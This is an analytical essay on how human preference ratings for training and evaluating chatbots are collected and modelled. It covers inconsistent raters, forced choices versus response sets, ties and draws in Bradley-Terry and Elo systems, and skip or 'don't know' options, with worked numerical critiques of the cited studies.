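Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response and recommend a different treatment for each:

- A non-attitude carries no information about the rater's values, so developers should drop it or give it less weight.
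- A constructed preference carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and improve the way they ask.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misunderstood it or wasn't paying attention. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference belongs in the training data, even if the rater's view is still taking shape.

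They looked for these types in two public datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models. Raters scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Up to four different models answered the first message in a conversation. The model whose answer the rater scored highest then gave two answers to each later message.

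The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to comply with each of 150 requests. Each person rated every request once, in random order.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how similar prompts were using software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with a maximum similarity of 1. They paired ratings by the same person if the prompts' similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM, or 0.70 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

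| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates don't measure how many ratings were given without a preference. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. If such shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whatever their cause. If a rater's opinion stayed the same but each use of the slider added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two scores would differ by more than 15 points on 29% of exact repeats. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds such noise.

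Many of the PRISM pairs also weren't repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 of those also had the same answer. In the other 70, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which may be reasonable.

A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher PRISM rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The size of this pool suggests that it consists mostly of different models' answers to the same opening message. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers make six pairs, so there can be at most 48,066 such pairs. The purpose of the task was to give those answers different scores. The median rater's 56.4% is much closer to the rate for this larger pool than to the rate for the smaller one.

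### Forty-four exact repeats

The best evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated the same answer twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. To classify each pair, the researchers considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, how the scores differed, whether different criteria supported different scores, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the answer.

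| Type | Pairs | Share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

One rater scored the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 one time and 15 another, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. A rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's message, and the researchers classed this as an artifact. The only genuine but unsettled preference was a rater's scores of 63 and 85 for a chatbot response that agreed with a political statement.

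The 57% is a share of pairs the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, as they acknowledge. The 25 non-attitudes would be 25% of all exact repeats if PRISM contained 100 of them, but only 2.5% if it contained 1,000. The selection also makes genuine preferences rare in the table, because a stable preference seldom produces a 15-point gap.

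The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of the content, since generic content was one of their reasons for calling something a non-attitude. They report that all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, while none of the pairs with subjective or value-laden content were. They take this pattern as support for the categories, but it partly results from how they assigned the labels.

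Some of the repeats may not test stability over time. When a PRISM model produced the same text twice in reply to one message, the rater saw both copies in the same turn.

### Different wording in PluriHarms

The researchers tested framing consistency, which is whether people give the same rating when only the wording changes, using seven pairs of similar requests from PluriHarms. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and one request in each of the other four to be more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

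On the equivalent pairs, raters' two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of comparisons, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. On the other four pairs, the scores differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction in 7.9% of comparisons. These reversals and the differences of more than 30 points together make up 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%.

That is far below the 35.7% reported earlier for the same 673 comparisons. The higher figure counts any gap of 15 points as inconsistent, even on the four pairs where the researchers expected a gap. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the rater correctly gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons.

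The three equivalent pairs produced quite different results:

| Requests | Average scores | Raters who differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair looks most like a framing effect, because the average score fell by 15 points. One rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. But the first version mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximizing power output, and a reader could reasonably find the first more sinister. In the app pair, individual scores changed a lot but the averages hardly moved, so the changes must have gone in both directions. That looks more like noise, or people reading the requests differently, than wording that shifts everyone's scores in the same direction.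 The two app requests may also differ in actual harm, because the first specifies "without exploiting them", and the researchers treated a stated safe purpose as a real difference in harm on a pair about self-injury.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the study can't show how much scores would have changed with identical wording. If 15% of raters would have shifted by more than 30 points anyway, different wording explains very little of the 16.7%. A follow-up survey found a significant framing effect for one of two pairs, but it had only 15 participants.

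### Lenient raters and flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases harm ratings in one direction. For this they use a new measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. The ratio for each rater and theme is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

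A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. Raters with below-median ratios scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

However, the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would give the same request the same score again. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Suppose two raters score five privacy requests, from the mildest to the worst, and the variance of each rater's random sets averages 1,000:

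| | Scores | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 62.5 | 0.06 |
| Lenient rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Both raters rank the requests in the same order and might give exactly the same scores a month later. Yet the lenient rater gets a ratio of 1, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The link between leniency and inconsistency could therefore come from lenient raters who draw finer distinctions.

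Even a proper retest wouldn't show that the more consistent raters are right. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the half with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. A developer would use only the low-ratio half, which changed the verdict on 11.3% of requests.

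Some of those 17 may have changed only because the filter removed half the raters, and the researchers report no comparison with a random half. Li and colleagues also filled the dataset with borderline requests, where verdicts flip easily. In an ordinary dataset with more clear-cut cases, the same filter would probably change fewer verdicts.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict a rater's ratio, so a developer can't screen for it at recruitment. They leave open whether filtering on the ratio produces a better reward model, which they didn't test. Filtering would mostly select stricter raters, and the resulting model might simply refuse more borderline requests.

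### Variation as a weak preference

On a rival view, a rater who changes their mind between occasions has a weak preference that researchers can measure. Random utility models assume that each answer has a stable value for the rater, plus a fluctuation that differs each time, and that the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the fluctuations follow a suitable distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. For a rater who picks A over B on 75% of occasions, the gap between the stable values is then ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and a developer can train a model on that gap.

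Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but reply that it doesn't separate them from two other cases. In the first, a non-attitude, the rater has no underlying preference for the variation to reveal. In the second, the variation follows the wording or the order of the answers, and a model shouldn't learn it.

The first part of the reply is correct, but its practical importance depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes in each of two groups:

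- In the first group, 20% of people always prefer A and the rest toss a coin. If everyone votes again, 60% repeat their choice.
- In the second group, everyone picks A with a probability of 0.60 each time. If everyone votes again, 52% repeat their choice.

One round of votes isn't enough to tell these groups apart, and even with a second round it would take about 300 people. A reward model trained on either group learns the same gap, and A is the better choice for both. But if a developer wants a model to reflect each person's own preferences, only a fifth of the first group would give them anything to learn.

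The second part of the reply is more serious for training, because if every rater sees the same slanted wording, the effect of that wording becomes part of the label. A random utility model can include a term for wording, but estimating it requires data from more than one version of the wording.

One PRISM case shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. A user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored this reply three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. But the rater might have given 100 because the greeting was exactly right, 10 because it hadn't helped with anything, and 50 because there was nothing to judge. The scores would then reflect a constructed preference. Carelessness is also possible. A score of exactly 50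 appears in four of the paper's nine PRISM examples, and if the slider starts in the middle, some of those raters may not have moved it.

In the second case, someone asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take sides. One rater scored this answer 87 one time and 54 the other. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the answer can look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. But a rater with a settled opinion of about 70, whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15 points, would produce a gap this large on 12% of repeats. Because the researchers looked only at large gaps, they were bound to find some that noise could explain.

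A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Raters would score the neutral answer several more times, sometimes after being asked whether chatbots should give opinions on celebrities and sometimes after being asked whether chatbots dodge questions. The preference would be constructed if the scores changed with the preceding question, and stable but noisy if they scattered equally around 70 in both cases.

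For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and offering an "unsure" option. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the measured match rate for a rater whose answers match 70% of the time has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who guesses on clear-cut pairs, but not to show which of a rater's choices had an opinion behind them.

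## What forced choices and ties hide

A rater can have a settled opinion that doesn't fit the rating form. Suppose a chatbot tells someone on warfarin who has a headache to take paracetamol and call the clinic in the morning, and a doctor has to mark on a form whether this advice is safe. The doctor may find both "Yes" and "No" reasonable, because the prompt doesn't mention the person's age or whether they fell. The doctor would hold the same view a month later, so it isn't a non-attitude. But the form accepts only one answer, and the doctor picks "Yes".

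In a forced choice, the rater must pick exactly one of the offered answers. The rater's response set is every answer they consider reasonable. A "Yes" can come from a rater who accepts only Yes or from one who accepts both Yes and No, and the two look identical in the data.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) gives two reasons why an item may have more than one correct answer. The item may be ambiguous, meaning it lacks the context needed to tell what someone intended. Or the question may be vague, because it uses a loosely defined concept such as "stereotype".

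### From an opinion to a recorded answer

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model how raters' opinions become forced choices:

1. Each rater has a stable response set, the answers they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. The vector $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters with each possible set.
2. Raters make mistakes, such as overlooking a reason for one of the answers. The error matrix $E$ gives the probability that a rater with one stable set reports another.
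3. Raters pick one answer from the set they have in mind. The forced-choice matrix $F$ gives the probability of each pick.
4. The observed shares of answers are the product, $O = F(E\theta^*)$.

Suppose 20% of raters accept only Yes, 50% accept only No and 30% would accept either, and nobody makes mistakes. If the raters who would accept either pick Yes nine times in ten, the observed share of Yes is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 47%. If they pick Yes one time in ten, the share falls to 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 23%. It roughly halves without anyone changing their opinion. A line in the instructions such as "when in doubt, answer No" could have this effect.

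Now suppose that a fifth of those who accept both overlook the case for Yes, and that the rest pick Yes nine times in ten:

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 \\ 0.50 \\ 0.30 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.416 \\ 0.584 \end{pmatrix}$$

The share of Yes drops from 47% to 42%. A developer who sees only the 42% can't tell how much of it comes from opinions, mistakes or habits of picking.

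Even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices don't determine how many of them hold each response set. Forced choices give one number, the share who pick Yes, but the three response sets have two unknown shares (the third follows because they add up to 100%). If 47% of raters pick Yes, the share who would accept Yes could be anything from 47% to 100%.

Forced choices also distort measured agreement. Two raters who each find both Yes and No acceptable hold the same opinion, but if each picks by tossing a coin, they will disagree half the time. If both always pick Yes, they will always agree, and nobody will notice that they also found No acceptable.

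Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "Maybe" option where possible and telling raters to choose it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. Raters then have a separate option for each combination of answers they might find reasonable. This works for yes-or-no questions but gets unwieldy for longer scales. A scale from 1 to 5 would need 31 options, or 15 if raters could only combine neighboring grades. Raters could instead tick every answer they find reasonable, but this may take them longer.

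### Choosing an automated judge

Forced choices can make a developer pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose a developer asks two AI judges many times whether a chatbot's answer is toxic. The human raters have the same opinions as in the first example, and those who accept both answers mostly pick No.

| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Picks Yes when forced | Accepts Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
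| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 23% | 77% | 0% | 23% | 23% |

Judge 2 matches people perfectly on forced choices, while judge 1 is off by 24 points. But judge 1 has the same response sets as people and differs only in how it resolves doubtful cases. If the developer suppresses every output that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, judge 1 makes the right decision and judge 2 makes the wrong one.

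Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this happens with real models. They assembled 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Eight commercial language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each item ten times under forced choice and ten times by response set. For each measure of agreement with human raters, the team picked the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical tasks. The first was content filtering, scored by decision consistency, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human raters agree on whether to allow or suppress the output. The second was prevalence estimation, scored by the error in the judge's estimate of how many outputs have a property.

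*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers nine models in its final version. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The largest gap was about 30% in the version with eight models, where it measured decision consistency on the toxicity task, and 34% in an early draft with five models.

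The gap can also be large in prevalence estimation. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first as a judge of summary fluency on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. On other tasks, forced choices and response sets led to the same choice of judge.

These results depend on simulated human opinions. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team had to assume how many people would have accepted a second answer. They did this with a parameter $\beta$, the probability that someone who picked No would also have accepted Yes. If $y$ is the observed share of Yes, the share who accept Yes is

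$$y + \beta(1 - y)$$

In the worked example, $\beta$ is 0.06 when raters who accept both answers mostly pick Yes and 0.35 when they mostly pick No. Both values give the correct total of 50%. Guerdan and colleagues varied $\beta$ for human raters across the range they had measured in the AI judges.

When $\beta$ was below about 0.2 or 0.3, one forced-choice measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, did almost as well as response sets. It is $\sum_k h_k \ln(h_k/j_k)$, where $h_k$ and $j_k$ are the shares of people's and the judge's answers that fall on option $k$. It uses the whole spread of answers rather than only the majority vote. At higher values of $\beta$, response sets were clearly better. A project that already has forced choices doesn't need to collect all its ratings again, because 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to estimate the correction and choose nearly as good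 a judge.

The practical tasks also use response sets to define the right decision, which favors methods that use response sets. That definition suits a developer who wants to suppress anything that enough people could reasonably call toxic. But in the worked example, 80% of people also accept "not toxic". A developer who wants to know which label people would pick if they had to choose one could reasonably treat the forced choices as the standard.

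### Raters who resolve doubts differently

The model assumes that all raters with the same response set for an item are equally likely to pick Yes. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, and their results give some reason to doubt it. On the fluency task, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across AI judges. People may vary as much, since a cautious moderator and a relaxed one could both find Yes and No reasonable for a comment but pick different answers.

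If nobody makes mistakes, such differences don't affect the total for a fixed group of raters. Suppose half of the raters who accept both answers pick Yes nine times in ten and the other half pick it one time in ten. The observed share of Yes is 35%, the same as if they all tossed a coin.

The differences matter when a developer compares groups or applies one group's correction to another. Suppose experienced moderators and crowd workers both have the response sets in the worked example, but when unsure, moderators usually choose Yes and crowd workers usually choose No. The moderators' forced choices will be 47% Yes and the crowd workers' 23%, which looks like a large difference of opinion. If the developer estimates $\beta$ from the moderators and uses it to correct the crowd workers' 23%, the result is 27%, far below the true 50%. The ratings in both formats should come from a random sample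 of the raters whose ratings the developer wants to correct.

A developer could test the assumption by asking the same people for both forced choices and response sets on the same items, in random order. On 20 items where a rater accepts both answers, someone who picks Yes 90% of the time will almost always pick it at least 15 times, while someone who tosses a coin has only a 2% chance of doing so. If raters accept both answers on 30% of items, each person has to rate about 67 items to reach 20 of these. Without such a test, a severity model would class a rater as severe for choosing "unsafe" whenever in doubt, even if that rater's opinions were the same as everyone else's.

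### How often people accept more than one answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysian participants three chatbot answers to each prompt and asked whether each answer was acceptable. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions where people's culture, religion or region might affect their view. To illustrate how a question can have more than one acceptable answer, they use the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

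Three people rated answers to each of 107 prompts and accepted 625 of the 963 answers (65%). On 85 prompts (79%), a majority of raters accepted each of at least two answers. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the other acceptable answers.

Chance would produce a figure close to 79%, so the result isn't evidence of shared support for several answers. If every rater accepted every answer with a probability of 0.65, regardless of its content, at least two answers would have majority support on about 80% of prompts. The count does show that these raters were willing to accept about two answers in three, which a forced choice would have hidden, but it doesn't show that they agreed on which ones. Evidence of agreement has to come from the reasons they wrote down.

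Chua and colleagues also report that keeping a single winner per prompt made answer A look dominant. A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had slightly more acceptances overall than A (220 against 212). Tie-breaking could explain most of A's lead. With three raters, two answers often have the same number of acceptances, and the paper allows any rule for choosing between them. If the software always chose the earlier letter, raters who accepted answers at random would give A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19.

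### Four meanings of a tie

In a pairwise comparison, a "Tie" button can have the same purpose as "Maybe". But raters use it for at least four different reasons:

| Meaning | Example with two answers to the warfarin question | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both rule out ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol | Both chatbots can handle this prompt |
| Equally bad | Both recommend ibuprofen | Both chatbots need fixing |
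| Not comparable | One is safer and the other much clearer, and the rater can't say which matters more | The choice depends on someone's priorities |
| Unable to tell | The rater doesn't know whether the suggested dose is safe | A better-informed rater might see a clear winner |

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so it learns the same thing from a tie between two dangerous answers as from a tie between two safe ones. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena addressed this by offering both "Tie" and "Both are bad". Scoring each answer separately also solves this problem. Raters who can't judge the answers need another option, such as leaving the item unrated.

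Philosophers distinguish equal options from incomparable ones by slightly improving one of them. If two answers are equally good, correcting a typo in one should make it the better answer. If the rater still can't choose, the two were not exactly equal. The test is less conclusive with real raters, who may not notice the typo or care about it.

### Ties in the Bradley-Terry model

In the basic Bradley-Terry model, one of the two answers always wins, so ties are impossible. Two extensions allow ties, and both use the gap between the two scores, $d = r_A - r_B$.

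Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a rater declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead adds a term $\nu$ for how readily raters declare ties:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

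If a third of comparisons between equal models end in a tie, then $\eta$ = 0.69 and $\nu$ = 1, and the predictions are:

| Gap $d$ | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 51% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 67% | 24% |

In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is always $e^d$, so for a single pair of models a developer can drop the ties and still get the right gap. If A wins 50 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 40, Davidson's model gives a gap of ln(50/10) = 1.61, and Rao and Kupper's gives 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 70 wins and B 30, for a gap of 0.85. All three methods put A ahead, but the largest gap is almost twice the smallest.

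Both extensions assume that ties become more common as two models get closer in quality. That fits ties between equally good answers, but not ties caused by the prompt. A strong chatbot and a weak one will tie almost every time if everyone asks for the capital of France, and they will also tie if everyone asks a question that neither can answer.

### Draws on leaderboards

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Some leaderboards use Elo, the chess rating system, in which a draw brings the two players' ratings closer together. If a chatbot rated 1300 is compared with one rated 1100, the higher-rated one has an expected score of 0.76. A draw counts as 0.5, so with a step size of 32 the higher-rated chatbot loses about eight points. This makes sense in chess, where a draw means that the weaker player held their own, but less sense if the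 question was so easy that both chatbots were bound to get it right.

Researchers tested four rating systems on three datasets of leaderboard votes. Leaving the ratings unchanged after draws made predictions of the outcomes, including draws, 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones.

These effects are modest. If 30% of other questions ended in a draw, about 41% of very easy ones would. The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that draws reflect easy questions, because counting a draw as half a win can shrink the gap between two models whatever caused the draw. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat every draw as evidence that two models are equally capable. A leaderboard could instead estimate a separate draw rate for each kind of question.

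### The case for forcing a choice

Removing the tie button can reveal small but real preferences. In an experiment in the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people choose which of two nearly equal pressures on a finger was greater. Even when people had no confidence in their answer, they were right about three times in five, which a tie button would have hidden.

The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers, A and B, of nearly equal quality, and 55% lean toward A. If they have to choose, A wins 550 to 450. Coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.2% of the time. If 70% of raters click "Tie" instead and the rest divide in the same proportion, A wins 165 to 135. Coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

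This argument requires that raters who would have clicked "Tie" lean toward one answer because of its content. Peirce and Jastrow could check each judgment against the actual pressures, but there is no such check for a preference between two chatbots. Raters with no preference may choose based on something irrelevant, such as length. Suppose 35% of raters prefer the short answer A, 25% prefer the long answer B, and 40% see no difference. With a tie button, A leads by 10 points. If raters are forced to choose and 80% of those who see no difference pick the longer answer, B wins 57% to 43%.

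Forcing a choice stops raters from clicking "Tie" to avoid reading, but it doesn't necessarily make them read. Someone who would have clicked "Tie" on every item may click at random instead, which on average has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win, but adds noise. Random clicking also makes careless raters harder to spot, because someone who marks 95% of pairs as ties stands out more than someone who picks each side half the time.

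A developer can keep the advantages of both formats by asking raters who click "Tie" which answer they would pick if they had to. The forced votes reveal any small preferences, and the ties show which votes came from people who saw little difference. But a tie then takes an extra click, so raters in a hurry will learn to avoid it. Asking everyone a second question, such as whether the other answer would also have been acceptable, removes that incentive but makes every item slower to rate.

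## What happens when raters may skip or say "don't know"

Asking for a best guess doesn't help much when a rater can't judge either answer. Suppose two answers to the warfarin question recommend different doses of paracetamol, and the rater doesn't know which is safe. With a skip option, the rater can leave the pair unrated or click "I don't know". The developer loses a rating that would have been little better than chance. But raters can also skip a pair they would have been able to judge with another minute's work.

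### Empty answers or saved effort

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some hold that people without an opinion will make one up if they have to answer, and that the option removes these made-up answers. Others reply that it also removes real opinions, because people who would have to think before answering can choose "don't know" instead. They call this "satisficing", which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

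Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, tested these views with nine experiments in three household surveys. Some people were offered a "no opinion" option, and others got the same question without it. If the option removed only empty answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time and more sensitive to relevant changes in the question, but they were neither. The option was also more popular late in the survey and among people who made little effort. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it may lose meaningful opinions without improving the remaining answers, and many survey organizations now leave it out.

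Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online, where most rating of AI outputs also happens. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone knew they could skip questions, but only a random half saw a "don't know" button. People without the button skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it skipped or clicked "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15%. A developer who tells raters in the instructions that they may skip, but doesn't put a button on the page, may therefore get almost no skips.

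People chose "don't know" least often on the minimum wage (6%) and most often on the estate tax (38.5%), which few people understand well. One person who chose it on the estate tax was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

People who answered despite having the button were surer of their answers than people without it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This can happen without anyone becoming surer, because the average rises when unsure people opt out. Elkjær and Wlezien see this as evidence that the button removes answers from people who have no real opinion. However, people with real but weak opinions may also be the quickest to press it to save effort.

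They also estimated how many of the missing answers would have been random. Without the button, average support for the policies was 67.3%. With it, support among those who gave an opinion was about one percentage point higher. Random answers pull support toward 50%, so if a share $r$ of the answers without the button were random,

$$67.3 = (1-r) \times 68.3 + r \times 50$$

This gives $r$ = 5.5%, or about 37% of the 15% who would have clicked "don't know". The other 63% would have given a real opinion. The calculation assumes that this 63% have the same opinions on average as those who answer anyway. It also depends on a one-point difference that could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.12), so the random share of the missing answers could be from zero to about three quarters.

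The estimates differ greatly between people who did badly and well on a short political quiz:

| | Least informed | Best informed |
|---|---|---|
| Say "don't know" on average | 22.5% | 10.7% |
| Say "don't know" about the estate tax | 56% | 28% |
| Would otherwise have answered at random (share of "don't knows") | 73% | 4% |

Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right, because the button mostly removes guesses from people who know little and real opinions from people who know a lot. On the estate tax, the least informed people split about evenly when there was no button, but when there was one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. But on three of the eight policies, the least informed didn't show the expected shift, perhaps because they answered from a rule of thumb instead of guessing.

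Raters of AI outputs have an extra reason to save effort, because many are paid and work for hours. If a skip pays as much as a rating, the easiest way to earn money is to skip everything, but if it pays nothing, a rater who doesn't know has a reason to guess.

### Accuracy against coverage

Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs of answers with a known better answer. Raters are right on 95% of the 600 easy pairs and 55% of the 400 hard ones. If they have to rate everything, they get 570 easy pairs and 220 hard ones right, for an accuracy of 79%. Skipping hard pairs raises accuracy but reduces coverage, the share of pairs that get a rating:

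| Hard pairs skipped | Coverage | Correct ratings | Accuracy | Hard pairs' share of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 790 | 79% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 735 | 82% | 33% |
| 200 | 80% | 680 | 85% | 25% |
| 300 | 70% | 625 | 89% | 14% |
| 400 | 60% | 570 | 95% | 0% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. Two vendors could use the same raters for the same work and advertise 89% and 79% accuracy, so an accuracy figure means little without the coverage.

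Skipping removes 300 hard ratings, 135 of which would have been wrong, but it also makes it harder to find out which answer is better on a hard pair. If each rater is independently right 55% of the time, a developer needs about 163 votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time. If three quarters of raters skip, the developer has to show the pair to about 650 people to collect those votes.

Skipping raises accuracy only if raters skip the pairs they are more likely to get wrong. If they skip 300 easy pairs because the texts are long, accuracy falls from 79% to 72%. If they skip 300 pairs at random, accuracy stays at 79%, but the developer loses 30% of the data. A developer with gold items can check whether raters skip the difficult ones more often than the long ones.

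### Which ratings go missing

Skips would do little harm if the missing ratings resembled the rest. They usually don't, because raters skip when they find a pair hard, and chatbots may differ most on exactly those pairs. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of comparisons on easy prompts, but only 30% on hard ones, where B is more careful:

| | A's wins on easy prompts | A's wins on hard prompts | A's win rate |
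|---|---|---|---|
| Raters must choose | 360 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 48% |
| Raters skip 300 hard prompts | 360 of 600 | 30 of 100 | 56% |

Allowing raters to skip has put A ahead, even though the chatbots and the raters' judgements are unchanged. The developer can correct this by giving the two kinds of prompt their original weights: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. The correction works in this example because the 100 hard prompts with a rating resemble the 300 without one. Statisticians would call these ratings "missing at random" once the type of prompt is accounted for.

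The correction fails if skipping also depends on which answer the rater would have chosen. Perhaps B's best answers are technical, and raters who lean toward B often skip because they can't verify the details. Raters skip 224 of the 280 hard comparisons that B would have won and 76 of the 120 that A would have won. A wins 44 of the 100 that remain, so the corrected win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 44% = 54%, still above the true 48%. The skipped ratings are not missing at random, and no one can detect the error from the recorded votes alone.

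When raters skip hard pairs, the reward model also has fewer of them to learn from. Suppose that the more confident-sounding answer wins 70% of easy comparisons but only 40% of hard ones, where caution is more useful. A simple reward model that uses only tone learns the overall rate. If raters judge all 1,000 pairs, 400 of them hard, the confident answer wins 58%, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. If they skip 300 of the hard pairs, it wins about 66%, and the gap doubles to 0.65. A chatbot trained on that reward would learn to sound confident even on the questions that raters felt unable to judge. A larger reward model could learn that hard questions call for a different tone, but it would have to do so from 100 examples instead of 400.

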